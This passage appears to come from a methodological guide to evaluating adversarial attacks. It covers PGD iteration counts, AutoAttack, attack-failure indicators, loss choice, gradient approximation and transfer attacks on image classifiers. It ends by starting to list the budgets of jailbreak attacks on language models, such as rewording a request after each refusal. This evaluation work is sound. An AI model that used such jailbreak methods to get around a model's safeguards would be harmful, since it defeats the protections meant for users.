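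The attack was PGD with an ℓ2 radius of 0.25. The researchers chose this small radius because few of the encoders have any protection against attacks, and at larger radii the attack succeeds on nearly every image. They compared a shallow evaluation of 10 steps with a deep one of 200. Each evaluation used five restarts at each of two step sizes, ε/4 and ε/10, for ten runs per image, plus a single-step attack. Ten steps of ε/4 add up to 2.5ε, which is more than the ball's diameter of 2ε.

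Huang and colleagues measured survival, the share of correctly classified images on which the right class still scored highest after the attack. For ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, survival fell from 60.1% at 10 attack steps to 8.4% at 200. DINO ViT-S/16, a smaller transformer trained without labels, lost only 2.0 points. Across all 42 encoders, 36% of the image–encoder pairs that survived 10 steps failed at 200, and 17 encoders lost at least 20 points.

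An encoder ranked near the top at 10 steps was about as likely to collapse later as one ranked near the bottom. Huang and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.006 between survival at 10 steps and the later loss. This statistic is +1 when two orderings agree, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated.

Restarts did not make up for short runs. ViT-B/16 kept its 60.1% against ten runs per image, because each run stopped after ten steps.

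Even 200 steps were not quite enough for this encoder. In a separate run, its survival fell from 8.2% at 200 steps to 5.9% at 500. Huang and colleagues justify stopping at 200 because ranking the encoders by their losses up to 200 or up to 500 steps gives almost the same order (a correlation of +0.996). That is sufficient for comparing encoders, which is their purpose, but not for claiming that ViT-B/16 has 8.4% robust accuracy, which would fail the doubling check.

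Short runs are common because long ones take much more GPU time. The paper's main text reports attack times of 2.15 GPU-hours for the shallow evaluation and 41.03 for the deep one. An appendix gives the same two numbers as the range of attack times for individual encoders. The main text is probably right, because a 19-fold rise in time fits a 20-fold increase in steps. Huang and colleagues point out that *Battle of the Backbones*, a 2023 comparison of pretrained networks, used 20-step PGD for its ImageNet robustness results.

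### Using drift to choose which models to test harder

The shallow run does contain a warning, though not in its survival rate. For each image, let M be the margin, the score of the right class minus that of its closest competitor. An attacker who knows only the gradient g of this margin at the original image can predict how far a single step to the edge of the ball would lower it. For ℓ2 the predicted drop is L = ε‖g‖. Let D₁ be the drop that this step really produces, and D₁₀ the largest drop found by the single step and the ten-step runs together. Huang and colleagues define drift as

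ρ₁₀ = (D₁₀ − D₁) / L.

Suppose L = 2 and the correct class leads by M = 3. The single step lowers the margin by 1.2 and the ten-step attack lowers it by 2.4, so the image is still classified correctly with a margin of 0.6. Its drift is (2.4 − 1.2)/2 = 0.6. If 200 steps lower the margin by 3.2, drift rises to 1.0 and the image is misclassified.

Drift is large when the attack gains a lot by turning away from its initial direction. In 600 saved attacks, drift had a correlation of +0.982 with the part of the gain that came from sideways movement. If ten steps have already gained much by turning, further steps will probably gain more. Dividing by L makes networks with different score scales comparable. Across encoders, median drift had a correlation of +0.811 with later loss, compared with only +0.580 for median gain without the division.

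| Encoder | Median drift at 10 steps | Survival lost from 10 to 200 steps (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-S/16 | 0.16 | 2.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.18 | 3.4 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S/14 | 0.41 | 11.4 |
| DeiT3 ViT-B/16 | 0.43 | 15.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.57 | 30.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.68 | 51.7 |
| Swin-B | 0.94 | 45.4 |

Drift can help an evaluator decide which encoders to attack when compute is limited. If the evaluator can run the 200-step attack on only 11 of the 42 encoders, choosing those with the highest drift finds 11 of the 17 that lose at least 20 points. Choosing those with the highest shallow survival finds 5, and choosing at random would find 4.5 on average.

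The correlation of +0.811 is less precise than it looks, because the pool contains many closely related encoders. When Huang and colleagues resampled whole families of encoders, the 95% interval ran from +0.423 to +0.945. A separate set of 11 encoders gave +0.882, and an ℓ∞ attack at 0.375/255 gave +0.819. As the ℓ∞ radius grew to 1/255, the correlation fell to +0.388, because hardly any images survived even the shallow attack, leaving few for a deeper attack to break.

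The study also provides little evidence about networks built to be robust. Huang and colleagues tested four of them at the same ℓ2 radius of 0.25, and none lost any survival between 10 and 200 steps. But that radius is half the customary one for CIFAR-10 and far below the 3.0 that evaluators use on ImageNet, so the attacks didn't push these networks near their limits. Whether drift predicts their losses at customary radii remains untested.

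### AutoAttack's automatic step size and fixed ensemble

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack in 2020 so that authors would not have to choose these settings. Its core is Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. APGD starts with a step of twice the radius. At preset checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best point found so far. This lets APGD explore the ball with large steps before refining the result with small ones.

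The ensemble runs four attacks with fixed settings: APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with a second loss function, a minimum-norm attack called FAB, and Square, a random search that uses no gradients. Croce and colleagues built the RobustBench leaderboard on it later that year, so every entry is tested with the same attacks and no author can gain by tuning them badly. They generally exclude models with random components, with gradients that are mostly zero, or with an optimisation loop at prediction time, because standard attacks are less reliable on these.

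Evaluators still need to check the number of iterations when the step size is automatic. Huang and colleagues also ran APGD with cross-entropy on their encoders, at 10 and 100 steps. With the longer run, accuracy fell from 55.5% to 28.0% on one of the ConvNeXt networks, but only from 81.6% to 80.5% on DINO ViT-S/16. The evaluator has to start a new run for each length rather than extend a shorter one, because APGD places its checkpoints according to the planned number of steps.

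AutoAttack is still the reference point in 2026. Scionis and colleagues call it the de facto standard for robustness benchmarks and compare their own method against it. Their main criticism is that it doesn't show how close its result is to the lowest accuracy any known attack could reach. They also object that users cannot adjust the balance between attack strength and computation. AutoAttack uses most of its passes on images that survive the attack, so its average in their tests fell as low as 183 passes per image on a network with 0% robust accuracy.

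### Automatic warnings of a failed attack

Thirteen defences published after the 2019 checklist were found to have overstated their robustness, so written advice was not enough to prevent weak evaluations. In response, *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) introduced six automatic tests, each linked to a known failure and a way to fix it.

One of them puts a number on the loss plot. It keeps track of the best loss found so far and computes how much of the total improvement came in the last ten iterations:

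D = (best loss at the end − best loss ten steps earlier) / (total improvement over the run).

If D is 1% or more, the optimisation is incomplete, and the evaluator should raise the number of iterations or the step size. A ten-step attack that makes any progress always fails this test, because its last ten steps are the whole run. Two of the flawed evaluations that Pintor and colleagues mention used 7 and 10 steps. An attack that improves at a steady rate makes 10/n of its total gain in the last ten of n steps, so the test detects this in runs of up to 1,000 steps, but it could miss slower progress in a longer run.

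Another test looks for "silent success", in which the attack passes through an adversarial example but ends on an image that the model classifies correctly. The PGD code in four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned only the final image, so the evaluation recorded a failure. A wrapper that keeps the best image found during the attack fixes this.

The remaining tests flag the following problems:

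- The gradient is zero, or the software cannot compute it.
- The loss changes by 10% or more under tiny random changes to the input.
- An adversarial example works on a stand-in model but not on the real one.
- The attack fails even with no limit on the radius.

Pintor and colleagues recommend checking the gradient and the stability of the loss on a few images before the main attack, because a problem with either would make a full run useless.

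These tests are diagnostic aids, and leaderboards still rank models by attack results. But later tools include one of the repairs. *AttackBench* monitors every pass through the model and keeps the best adversarial example, whatever the attack's own code returns.

### One attack in several implementations

Two evaluators who both report "APGD" may have run attacks of very different strength. *AttackBench* tests 102 implementations of 20 attacks from six libraries and the original authors' code. Each runs with its default settings and at most 2,000 passes per image, which for ordinary PGD means 1,000 steps.

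Its score, optimality, compares an attack's robustness curve with the lowest known one, which uses the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found for each image. Let ρ be clean accuracy, ε₀ the radius at which this lowest curve reaches zero, A the area under the curve from the attack in question, and A* the area under the lowest curve, both measured up to ε₀. Then

optimality = (ρ·ε₀ − A) / (ρ·ε₀ − A*).

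An attack scores 1 if it matches the best known distance on every image, and 0 if it finds no adversarial examples within ε₀, because its curve then stays at clean accuracy. The benchmark averages the score over several models.

The score depends on the shape of a model's curve as well as on the attack. Suppose the distances for the ten-image models A and B are the best known, and an attack overestimates each nonzero distance by 1/255. On model A, ρ·ε₀ is 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, the best area is 7.9 and the attack's area is 8.7, so its optimality is 1.2/2.0 = 60%. On model B, the same error gives 9.2/10.0 = 92%. An optimality of 92% therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed error in robust accuracy.

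On CIFAR-10 under ℓ1, the original APGD code scored 90.9% and the version in the ART library scored 26%. *AttackBench* attributes the gap to the default number of random starts, which is five in ART and one in the original. APGD works at a fixed radius, so the benchmark has to repeat it at different radii to find the smallest change. The extra starts used up the 2,000 passes before it could try smaller radii. More restarts can only help when passes are unlimited, but under a cap they leave fewer passes for the rest of the attack.

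The gap was as wide on ImageNet. APGD from the AdvLib library scored 95.9% under ℓ2 and 97.0% under ℓ∞, while the original code scored 36.2% and 39.1%. The two versions use different loss functions by default. To make a result reproducible, a report therefore needs to give the library, its version and every setting, including defaults, along with the name of the attack.

None of the attacks that ranked first uses a fixed step size, which supports Croce and Hein's choice to avoid one, although the advantage can be modest. Under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, the best attack, a variant of APGD, scored 97.6%, and ordinary PGD from AdvLib scored 93.2%. No attack reached 100% under any norm, so even the best one missed smaller changes that others found.

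### Ensembles with a fixed budget against AutoAttack

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues used the same optimality score to build attack ensembles that stay within a chosen number of passes. Their method starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more passes to whichever attack in the pool raises average optimality most per extra pass. No single run may use more than 1,000 passes, or 500 steps. They built ensembles at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image, each extending the one before it. They chose the allocations on 17 defences and tested them on 13 others.

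The largest ℓ∞ ensemble used 8,700 of its 12,000 passes for restarts, and under ℓ1 the figure was 9,300. Several runs received only 600 or 700 passes although 1,000 were available. Once a run has a few hundred steps, a new starting point seems to help more than a longer run, at least for these attacks. Huang and colleagues found the opposite for runs of ten steps, where adding steps helped more than restarting.

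The table shows on how many of the 13 test defences each 12,000-pass ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack.

| Norm | Over the whole curve | At the customary radius | Mean robust accuracy relative to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

The comparison is fairer at the usual radius, because Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at only ten radii and interpolated its curve between them.

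Under ℓ2, AutoAttack can overestimate robust accuracy by several percentage points. One ImageNet network, trained against ℓ∞ attacks, had 20.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ2 radius 3, 16.8% under the smallest ensemble and 15.5% under the largest. The attacks did not use equal computation, however. AutoAttack stops attacking an image once it succeeds, and it averaged 2,204 passes on this network, about half the budget of the smallest ensemble.

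Because the budgets are nested, comparing accuracy across them checks whether the attack has converged. For the same network under ℓ1, accuracy fell from 35.2% to 32.9% and then to 32.0%, so the attack was still finding adversarial examples in the last 4,000 passes. Under ℓ∞, accuracy was 54.1% at all three budgets.

Scionis and colleagues also suggest a way to save computation. If a new defence already has a lower curve at 4,000 passes than an established one has at 12,000, a user can reject it without running the remaining passes, because they can only lower the new curve. Their example is a network trained against three norms, whose ℓ∞ curve lies below that of the leading ℓ∞ defence at every radius. This approach assumes that the established defence's curve is close to the true one. A stronger attack could lower that curve too, and the order might then change.

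### When the curve is flat but the attack is wrong

A plateau shows that one attack has stopped improving, but a better attack may still exist, and automated tuning has sometimes found much stronger ones. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) presents A³, a tool that searches for an attack suited to each defence. It chooses among eight basic attacks, their settings and different loss functions, and it can remove or replace parts of the network that block the gradient. It tries 64 candidates on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, tests those on twice as many images, and repeats until one is left. It then looks for another attack to use on the images on which earlier attacks failed, up to three attacks in all.

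Yao and colleagues tested four common attacks on a group of defences at radius 4/255, comparing the libraries' default settings with the best configuration the search could find. With only the settings changed, the tuned attacks were 5.5% stronger on average than the best of the four defaults.

On ten of 24 defences, A³ found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. On the rest it did about as well, typically in half the time. One defence, which refuses inputs that look suspicious, had 77.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. A sequence of three attacks from A³ lowered that accuracy to 39.54%, and a sequence of eight lowered it to 26.87%.

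Another defence, which obscures its gradients, had a robust accuracy of 17.70% under A³ with a limit of 30 seconds per image for each attack. With the usual limit of three seconds, its robust accuracy was 63.56% under A³ and 64.91% under AutoAttack, and an evaluator might have taken this close agreement as a sign of convergence.

Scionis and colleagues mention A³ in 2026 as an extension of AutoAttack, but it has not replaced AutoAttack as the usual baseline, perhaps partly because it adds little on the kinds of models that fill most leaderboards. On five leading RobustBench entries, all trained on adversarial examples, its results were within 0.08 points of AutoAttack's, and the attacks it found were all variations of APGD. The large drops came from defences with detectors, random components or obscured gradients. A plateau under AutoAttack is therefore much better evidence that the attack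 was strong enough when the defence is another variant of adversarial training than when it works in a new way.

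## Varying the loss, gradient and substitute model used by the attack

An attack can converge and still miss adversarial examples because one of its proxies (the surrogate loss, an approximate gradient or a substitute model) is a poor fit for the network. More iterations will not fix this, so the evaluator has to try alternatives and report the result for each.

### Three losses and the effect of scale

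A classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. Write zᵢ for the logit of class i, y for the correct class, and pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ) for the probability that the model assigns to class i. Let z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎ and z₍₃₎ be the three largest logits in order. The attacker tries to maximise one of these losses:

- Cross-entropy: CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ exp(zⱼ)
- Logit margin, also known as the Carlini–Wagner or CW loss: (largest wrong logit) − z_y
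- Difference of logits ratio (DLR): [(largest wrong logit) − z_y] / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

The margin and the DLR loss are positive exactly when the model is wrong. Cross-entropy has no such threshold.

Suppose a three-class model gives logits of 4, 2 and 1, and the first class is correct. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant doesn't change which class the model predicts, but it affects different loss functions differently.

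| Logits | 1 − p_y | Logit margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 0.16 | −2 | −0.67 |
| 40, 20, 10 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | −20 | −0.67 |
| 400, 200, 100 | 1 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | −200 | −0.67 |

The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the image x is

∇CE = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes.

The wrong-class probabilities add up to 1 − p_y, so every term shrinks as the model becomes more confident. An ℓ∞ attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient does no harm until the computer rounds it to zero. Single precision cannot represent positive numbers much below 10⁻⁴⁵, so in the last row the gradient is exactly zero and PGD never leaves its starting point. The DLR loss and its gradient are the same in every row because the loss's numerator and denominator grow together. The margin's gradient does not vanish when the logits are large, but it depends on their scale,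 and Croce and Hein, who introduced the DLR loss, note that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask it too.

They found the problem in a CIFAR-10 defence from 2019, where nearly every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective. The network's clean accuracy was 81.30%. In their main evaluation, the automatic attack APGD reduced this to 79.67% with cross-entropy and to 41.16% with a version of the DLR loss, so an evaluator who tried only cross-entropy would have found almost no adversarial examples. An evaluator can easily check for this problem by dividing the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000, rerunning the attack, and reporting the share of gradient entries that are zero.

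### Losses that peak in the wrong place

An attack that maximises cross-entropy can fail even when nothing is wrong with its gradients. Suppose two altered images lie within the radius, and the first of three classes is correct. The first image gets probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, so the model classifies it correctly. The second gets 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15, so the model misclassifies it. Cross-entropy is 1.05 for the first image and 0.92 for the second, so the attack selects the first and fails. The logit margin, which is the largest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit, is −0.06 for the first and +0.12 for the second, so an attack that maximises it selects the second and succeeds. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a similar example in which even the exact maximum of cross-entropy leaves the predicted label unchanged, while maximising the margin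 changes it.

*Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern in a network trained on adversarial examples. Some failed attacks raised cross-entropy as much as successful ones. In the ten failures with the largest rise, the model's confidence was spread over many classes, with no single wrong class ahead.

A targeted loss avoids the scattering by pushing towards one chosen wrong class t. The targeted DLR loss is

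(z_t − z_y) / [z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2].

The targeted loss needs a different denominator because, with the original one, the loss would be exactly −1 for every image where the correct class ranked first and the target ranked third, so its gradient would be zero. The attacker runs the attack with this loss once for each of several targets and, if the threat model is untargeted, counts any wrong label as a success. A report should therefore state separately whether the goal was targeted and whether the loss was targeted.

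Croce and Hein found that targeted losses usually did better than untargeted ones, although an untargeted attack is in theory the easier task. They compared APGD using the untargeted DLR loss and five restarts with APGD using the targeted loss and nine target classes. The targeted version gave lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet. The largest gap was 12.5 points, from 48.41% to 35.93%. Nine runs take more computation than five, which may explain some of the small gaps but probably not the largest. On MNIST the untargeted version was stronger more often.

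### What 22 losses found

Xia and colleagues ran the broadest test of losses on CIFAR-10. Their 22 losses were cross-entropy and the logit margin, each with one untargeted version and ten targeted versions, one per class. They tested every loss on five networks, trained with different forms of adversarial training, using one full-access attack and four attacks transferred from substitute models. The table gives accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 0.024 for the network with standard adversarial training, whose clean accuracy was 81.8%.

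| Summary of the results | Cross-entropy only (5 attacks) | All 22 losses (110 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over attacks | 70.1% | 77.6% |
| Strongest single attack | 62.3% | 60.9% |
| Correct under every attack | 61.9% | 56.5% |

A mean over attacks depends more on which attacks the evaluator chose than on the model. Here the mean rose when the researchers added attacks, although extra attacks can only reveal more failures. Most of the 110 attacks were weak on this network. The ten target classes also appear to include the correct one, in which case two of the 22 losses could not work on any given image.

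The per-input worst case fell by 5.4 points, while the strongest single attack improved by 1.4. The results were similar on the other four networks, where the worst case fell by 5.1 to 6.1 points and the strongest attack improved by at most 1.4. No single loss was much better than cross-entropy, but different losses succeeded on different images.

Some of that gain may come from the additional computation. Using 22 losses takes 22 times as many runs, and restarting the attack with cross-entropy alone would probably have fooled the networks on a few more images. A fairer ablation would give the cross-entropy baseline 22 restarts. The PGD steps that Xia and colleagues describe also add up to only ε, while crossing the allowed range takes 2ε. Their largest drop in accuracy, to below 1% for all five networks, comes from adding other norms and attacks that shift the positions of pixels. These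 additions change the threat model, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of the loss.

New losses continue to appear. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, propose the probability margin, which is the largest wrong-class probability minus p_y. Its gradient is a weighted sum of two others:

∇PM = p_y · ∇(untargeted cross-entropy) + p_max · ∇(targeted cross-entropy),

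where p_max is the largest wrong-class probability and the targeted loss is log p_max. They compared losses on 29 leading RobustBench models and combined each main loss with several ways of choosing the steps, which separates the effect of the loss from that of the optimiser. The attack built on the new loss was stronger than existing single attacks. However, both terms vanish as p_y approaches 1, so the loss has the same weakness to large logits as cross-entropy. Adversarially trained models from a leaderboard are not the place to look for that weakness.

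### Approximating the gradient

Some defences process an image before classifying it, for example with JPEG compression, which rounds numbers. A rounding function looks like a staircase. It is flat between jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and no gradient reaches the pixels. Call the preprocessing g and the classifier f. The identity approximation, the simplest form of a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), gets around the problem as follows:

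1. Compute g(x) exactly and feed the result to f.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to g(x).
3. Apply that gradient to x, as if g had simply returned its input.
4. Take the step, project back inside the radius, and repeat with the real g.

This works if g(x) is close to x, as it is for mild compression or denoising. Carlini and colleagues suggest writing a differentiable version of the preprocessing where possible, and using the approximation otherwise. They also suggest testing the approximation by putting the same preprocessing in front of an undefended model and attacking that. If the attack fails there too, the approximation is probably at fault, because nothing else in the system should stop the attack.

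Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, list the identity approximation as ineffective on diffusion purifiers, which add noise to an image and then use an image-generating network to reconstruct a clean version. Computing the true gradient often exhausts the computer's memory, so they computed gradients through one tractable diffusion purifier, DDIM, and tried the resulting images on eight others. At ℓ∞ radius 4/255, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. Every purifier was paired with the same classifier, which the attacker knew exactly, so success could be lower against a system that is entirely private. Still, an evaluator who tried only the identity approximation could have mistaken its failure for a strong defence.

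Random defences need a different repair. If the model adds fresh noise each time it runs, the gradient from one run may point in an unhelpful direction. The attacker therefore averages over m random draws ω₁, …, ω_m before each step:

average gradient = (1/m) Σ ∇L(f(x; ω_k), y).

Averaging the gradient over m random draws of the defence is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Averaging reduces the random error by a factor of √m, so 20 draws reduce it by a factor of about 4.5 but require 20 times as much computation. Croce and Hein used 20 draws per step on most of the randomised defences they tested. One of these had a published robust accuracy of 52.8% at radius 8/255, which their ensemble of attacks lowered to 26.3%.

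As with the number of iterations, a report should state the number of draws, m, and show that doubling it does not change the result. It should also give results for the finished images on new draws, because an image that fools the model under one set of random numbers may fail under another. Croce and Hein repeated this final test five times and reported the mean and standard deviation.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend running the attack with the randomness fixed at a single value. This makes the defence deterministic, so the attack should succeed. If it doesn't, something other than the randomness is stopping it, and adding more random draws would waste computation. Once the attack works, the evaluator can restore the randomness gradually and measure how much the success rate falls. The fixed run is only a diagnostic, because a real attacker would not know the draw in advance.

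### Choosing a substitute model

A transfer attack has full access to a substitute model and none to the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) allows no queries to the target while the attacker builds the examples. An attacker who adjusts the examples based on the target's outputs is using a query-based attack, which belongs in a separate row.

Carlini and colleagues advise starting with a substitute model that is as similar to the target as possible and trained on the same data. If the defence adds layers to a standard network, the network without those layers is an obvious candidate because its gradients are intact. They also recommend a strong adversarially trained model and an ensemble of models. The attacker should keep optimising until the substitute is confidently wrong, because an example that barely crosses the substitute's decision boundary may not fool the target.

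Recent findings conflict on how much the substitute's robustness affects transfer. *RobustBlack* (2024) cites earlier findings that examples from non-robust networks do not transfer to adversarially trained ones. Wang and colleagues likewise found weak transfer between two networks of the same architecture when only one was robust, and stronger transfer between robust networks of different architectures. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports no clear relation. It ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, drew one substitute from each tenth of the ranking, and ran nine transfer attacks from each substitute. For every attack, the correlation between the substitute's robustness and transfer was between −0.5 and 0.5.

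These results are compatible if the change from an undefended substitute to a defended one matters most, and the exact degree of robustness matters less after that. But the study used only ten substitutes, and a correlation across ten points must exceed about 0.63 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so a moderate effect remains possible. The practical answer is to include at least one undefended and one defended substitute.

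*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2022) includes a table showing why each substitute model needs its own row. The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255 and 400 iterations. The results below are for one of the paper's baseline attacks, which randomly resizes and pads the image at each step. The first number in each cell is the success rate when any wrong label counts, and the second is the rate when only one chosen wrong label counts.

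| Substitute | Target: ResNet-50 | Target: DenseNet-121 | Target: VGG-16 | Target: Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | – | 99.0% / 62.6% | 99.0% / 57.2% | 57.7% / 1.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 98.2% / 30.2% | – | 98.1% / 32.1% | 67.6% / 1.4% |
| VGG-16 | 72.2% / 2.8% | 68.8% / 3.8% | – | 29.9% / 0.0% |
| Inception-v3 | 68.4% / 1.6% | 71.9% / 2.8% | 76.1% / 2.6% | – |

Averaging over the rows would hide large differences in targeted transfer between pairs of models. An evaluator who attacked DenseNet-121 using only Inception-v3 as a substitute would report 2.8% targeted success, while one who used only ResNet-50 would report 62.6%. Transfer also depends on direction. Targeted examples from ResNet-50 fool VGG-16 57.2% of the time, but those from VGG-16 fool ResNet-50 only 2.8% of the time.

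Qin and colleagues also attacked two defended networks with an ensemble, averaging the logits of four substitutes. Their best combination of methods achieved 91.6% untargeted and 26.0% targeted success on the harder of the two networks. An ensemble is worth reporting because it is often the strongest attack, but its result doesn't show which substitute was responsible, so the table should also include the individual substitutes.

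Transfer research commonly uses a radius of 16/255, which is rather large. Wang and colleagues argue that an untargeted attack at this radius may succeed by damaging the image rather than by exploiting a weakness shared by the substitute and target models. They prefer untargeted attacks at 4/255 or targeted ones at 16/255, and count only images that every compared model classified correctly before the attack. A row for random noise at the same radius would also help, since it shows how much accuracy the model loses to distortion alone. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review of hundreds of papers, finds that the field still lacks a standard way to evaluate transfer attacks, which may bias comparisons.

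### The ordering test

An attacker with full access to a model can do everything that a less informed attacker can. Gradient-based attacks with full access should therefore beat transfer attacks, attacks that only query the model, and random noise. If one of these weaker attacks does better, the gradient-based attack has missed adversarial examples, usually because of gradient masking, in which the defence makes the model's gradients unreliable for finding adversarial examples but doesn't remove them.

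Croce and Hein report a CIFAR-10 network with 79.28% clean accuracy that kept 39.99% under APGD with cross-entropy and 32.34% under APGD with the targeted DLR loss. FAB, which also relies on gradients, found no adversarial examples, but Square, which does not use gradients, cut accuracy to 20.44%. Smaller gaps in Square's favour are common on MNIST, where it was the strongest single attack on eight of nine networks. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, Square left 88.56% accuracy, against 90.57% for the best gradient-based attack. A two-point gap does not discredit the defence, but it means that the gradient-based result alone overstates robustness.

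The comparison has to go input by input, because averages can hide cases where the weaker attack succeeds and the stronger one fails. Suppose a full-access attack breaks 500 of 1,000 images and a transfer attack breaks 200, so the averages are in the expected order. If 40 of those 200 survived the full-access attack, robust accuracy is at most 46%, not 50%, and those 40 images are the ones to investigate. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking what such images have in common. For random noise, their checklist includes trying at least 10,000 draws per image.

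Wang and colleagues make the average version of the test easy to read by dividing the transfer success rate by the success rate of a full-access attack on the same target. A ratio above 1 is a reversal.

Passing the test for gradient masking proves less than failing it, because a badly chosen weak attack will always do worse than a full-access one. *HALO* (2025), which trains networks to recognise inputs unlike their training data, tested for masking with Square and with adversarial examples transferred to and from one rival method. Both attacks were somewhat weaker than PGD, which is some evidence against masking, though the transfer result covers only one substitute. *Fluently Lying* (2026) argues that masking is unlikely in an object detector because transfer attacks had almost no effect and full-access attacks had a strong one. But transfer attacks can also be ineffective because the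 substitute is a poor match, and the paper leaves query-based attacks and the complete AutoAttack suite to future work.

Comparing query-only and gradient attacks can be misleading when a defence is randomised. One such defence kept 78.61% accuracy under Square, which is query-only, and 48.81% under APGD, which uses gradients. APGD should be the stronger attack if the gradients are sound, but this result is weak evidence that they are, because noise in the outputs also makes a query-only search hard.

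### Whether one proxy is best everywhere

In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022) split known attacks into interchangeable parts: four losses, three ways of weighting the gradient (one of which leaves it unchanged), three norms, four optimisers, an optional random start, and an optional change of variables that keeps pixel values valid. Combining these parts in every possible way gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, of which 568 were new. They ran the attacks on seven datasets, from handwritten digits to network traffic and malware, against ordinary and adversarially trained models.

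None of the 576 attacks was best at every budget. Their rankings also changed from one kind of model to another. Under one ℓ2 threat model on MNIST, the ten best attacks on the ordinary network had a median rank of 445 on the robust one. An attack tuned on an undefended baseline may therefore be one of the worst available against the defence.

Sheatsley and colleagues found that cross-entropy beat the DLR loss in 96% of paired comparisons on the robust CIFAR-10 model, compared with about half on the ordinary model. DLR was stronger in Croce and Hein's tests of 43 ℓ∞ models, where mean robust accuracy was 54.00% under APGD with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the logit margin and 48.53% with DLR. The two results are not directly comparable, because Sheatsley and colleagues scored attacks over the whole range of budgets, while Croce and Hein used one radius and many published defences, including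 several with masked gradients, where DLR has its main advantage. Cross-entropy did better than DLR in all nine of Croce and Hein's tests on randomised defences, though six of the nine reused examples built on a single network.

APGD with the targeted DLR loss is a reasonable default. Among the four attacks in AutoAttack, it was never more than 12 points behind the best one on any of the 49 deterministic models. The largest shortfall was 89 points for APGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square and 59 for FAB. But 12 points is more than the improvement claimed for most new defences over old ones, so the default needs to be run alongside other attacks.

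### What to report for each proxy

A report should say what each proxy was, why the evaluator chose it, and what happened with the alternatives.

| Proxy | What to state | Alternatives to run |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate loss | The formula, the number of targets, and the share of zero gradients | Cross-entropy, a margin loss and targeted DLR, each with the same number of passes |
| Approximate gradient | Which component it replaces and with what | A differentiable version of the component, and an attack that needs no gradients |
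| Averaging over randomness | The number of draws per step and of repeated final tests | Twice as many draws, and a run with the randomness fixed |
| Substitute model | Architecture, training data, and clean and robust accuracy | The undefended baseline, a similar robust model and an ensemble |

The formula for the loss matters because loss names are unreliable. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) explains its choice of loss well. The researchers first used APGD with cross-entropy, but on one model it failed to bring accuracy to 0% even at an ℓ∞ radius of 255/255, where the attacker may replace the whole image. Extensive tuning did not help, so they switched to what they call a modified DLR loss. The formula they print has no denominator, which makes it the plain logit margin, so a reader who had only the name would reproduce a different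 attack.

Results for the alternatives can be reported briefly. Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of diverse, carefully tuned attacks to a long one of near-duplicates. Five variants of cross-entropy that agree to within half a point can share one row if it gives their range. An alternative that broke images the main attack missed should have its own row, with the number of those images.

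## Reporting attempts and attack settings for language models

An attack on a language model has no radius, and no step count that means the same thing for every attack. Some attackers send one request many times, some use a second model to reword it after each refusal, and some search for a long time before they send anything. A success rate of 80% could come from any of these, at very different cost. Six settings together do the job that radius, iterations and restarts do for images:

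- Target responses: how many answers the attacker may draw from the model under attack for each request.
- Helper calls: how often the attack uses other models, for example to reword requests or score answers.
- Search steps: how many rounds of improvement the attack runs, and how many separate searches it starts.
- Turns: how many messages the attacker may send while reacting to earlier answers.
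- Temperature: how much randomness the model uses when it picks each word. At 0 it takes the likeliest one.
- Response length: how long an answer may grow before the evaluator cuts it off.

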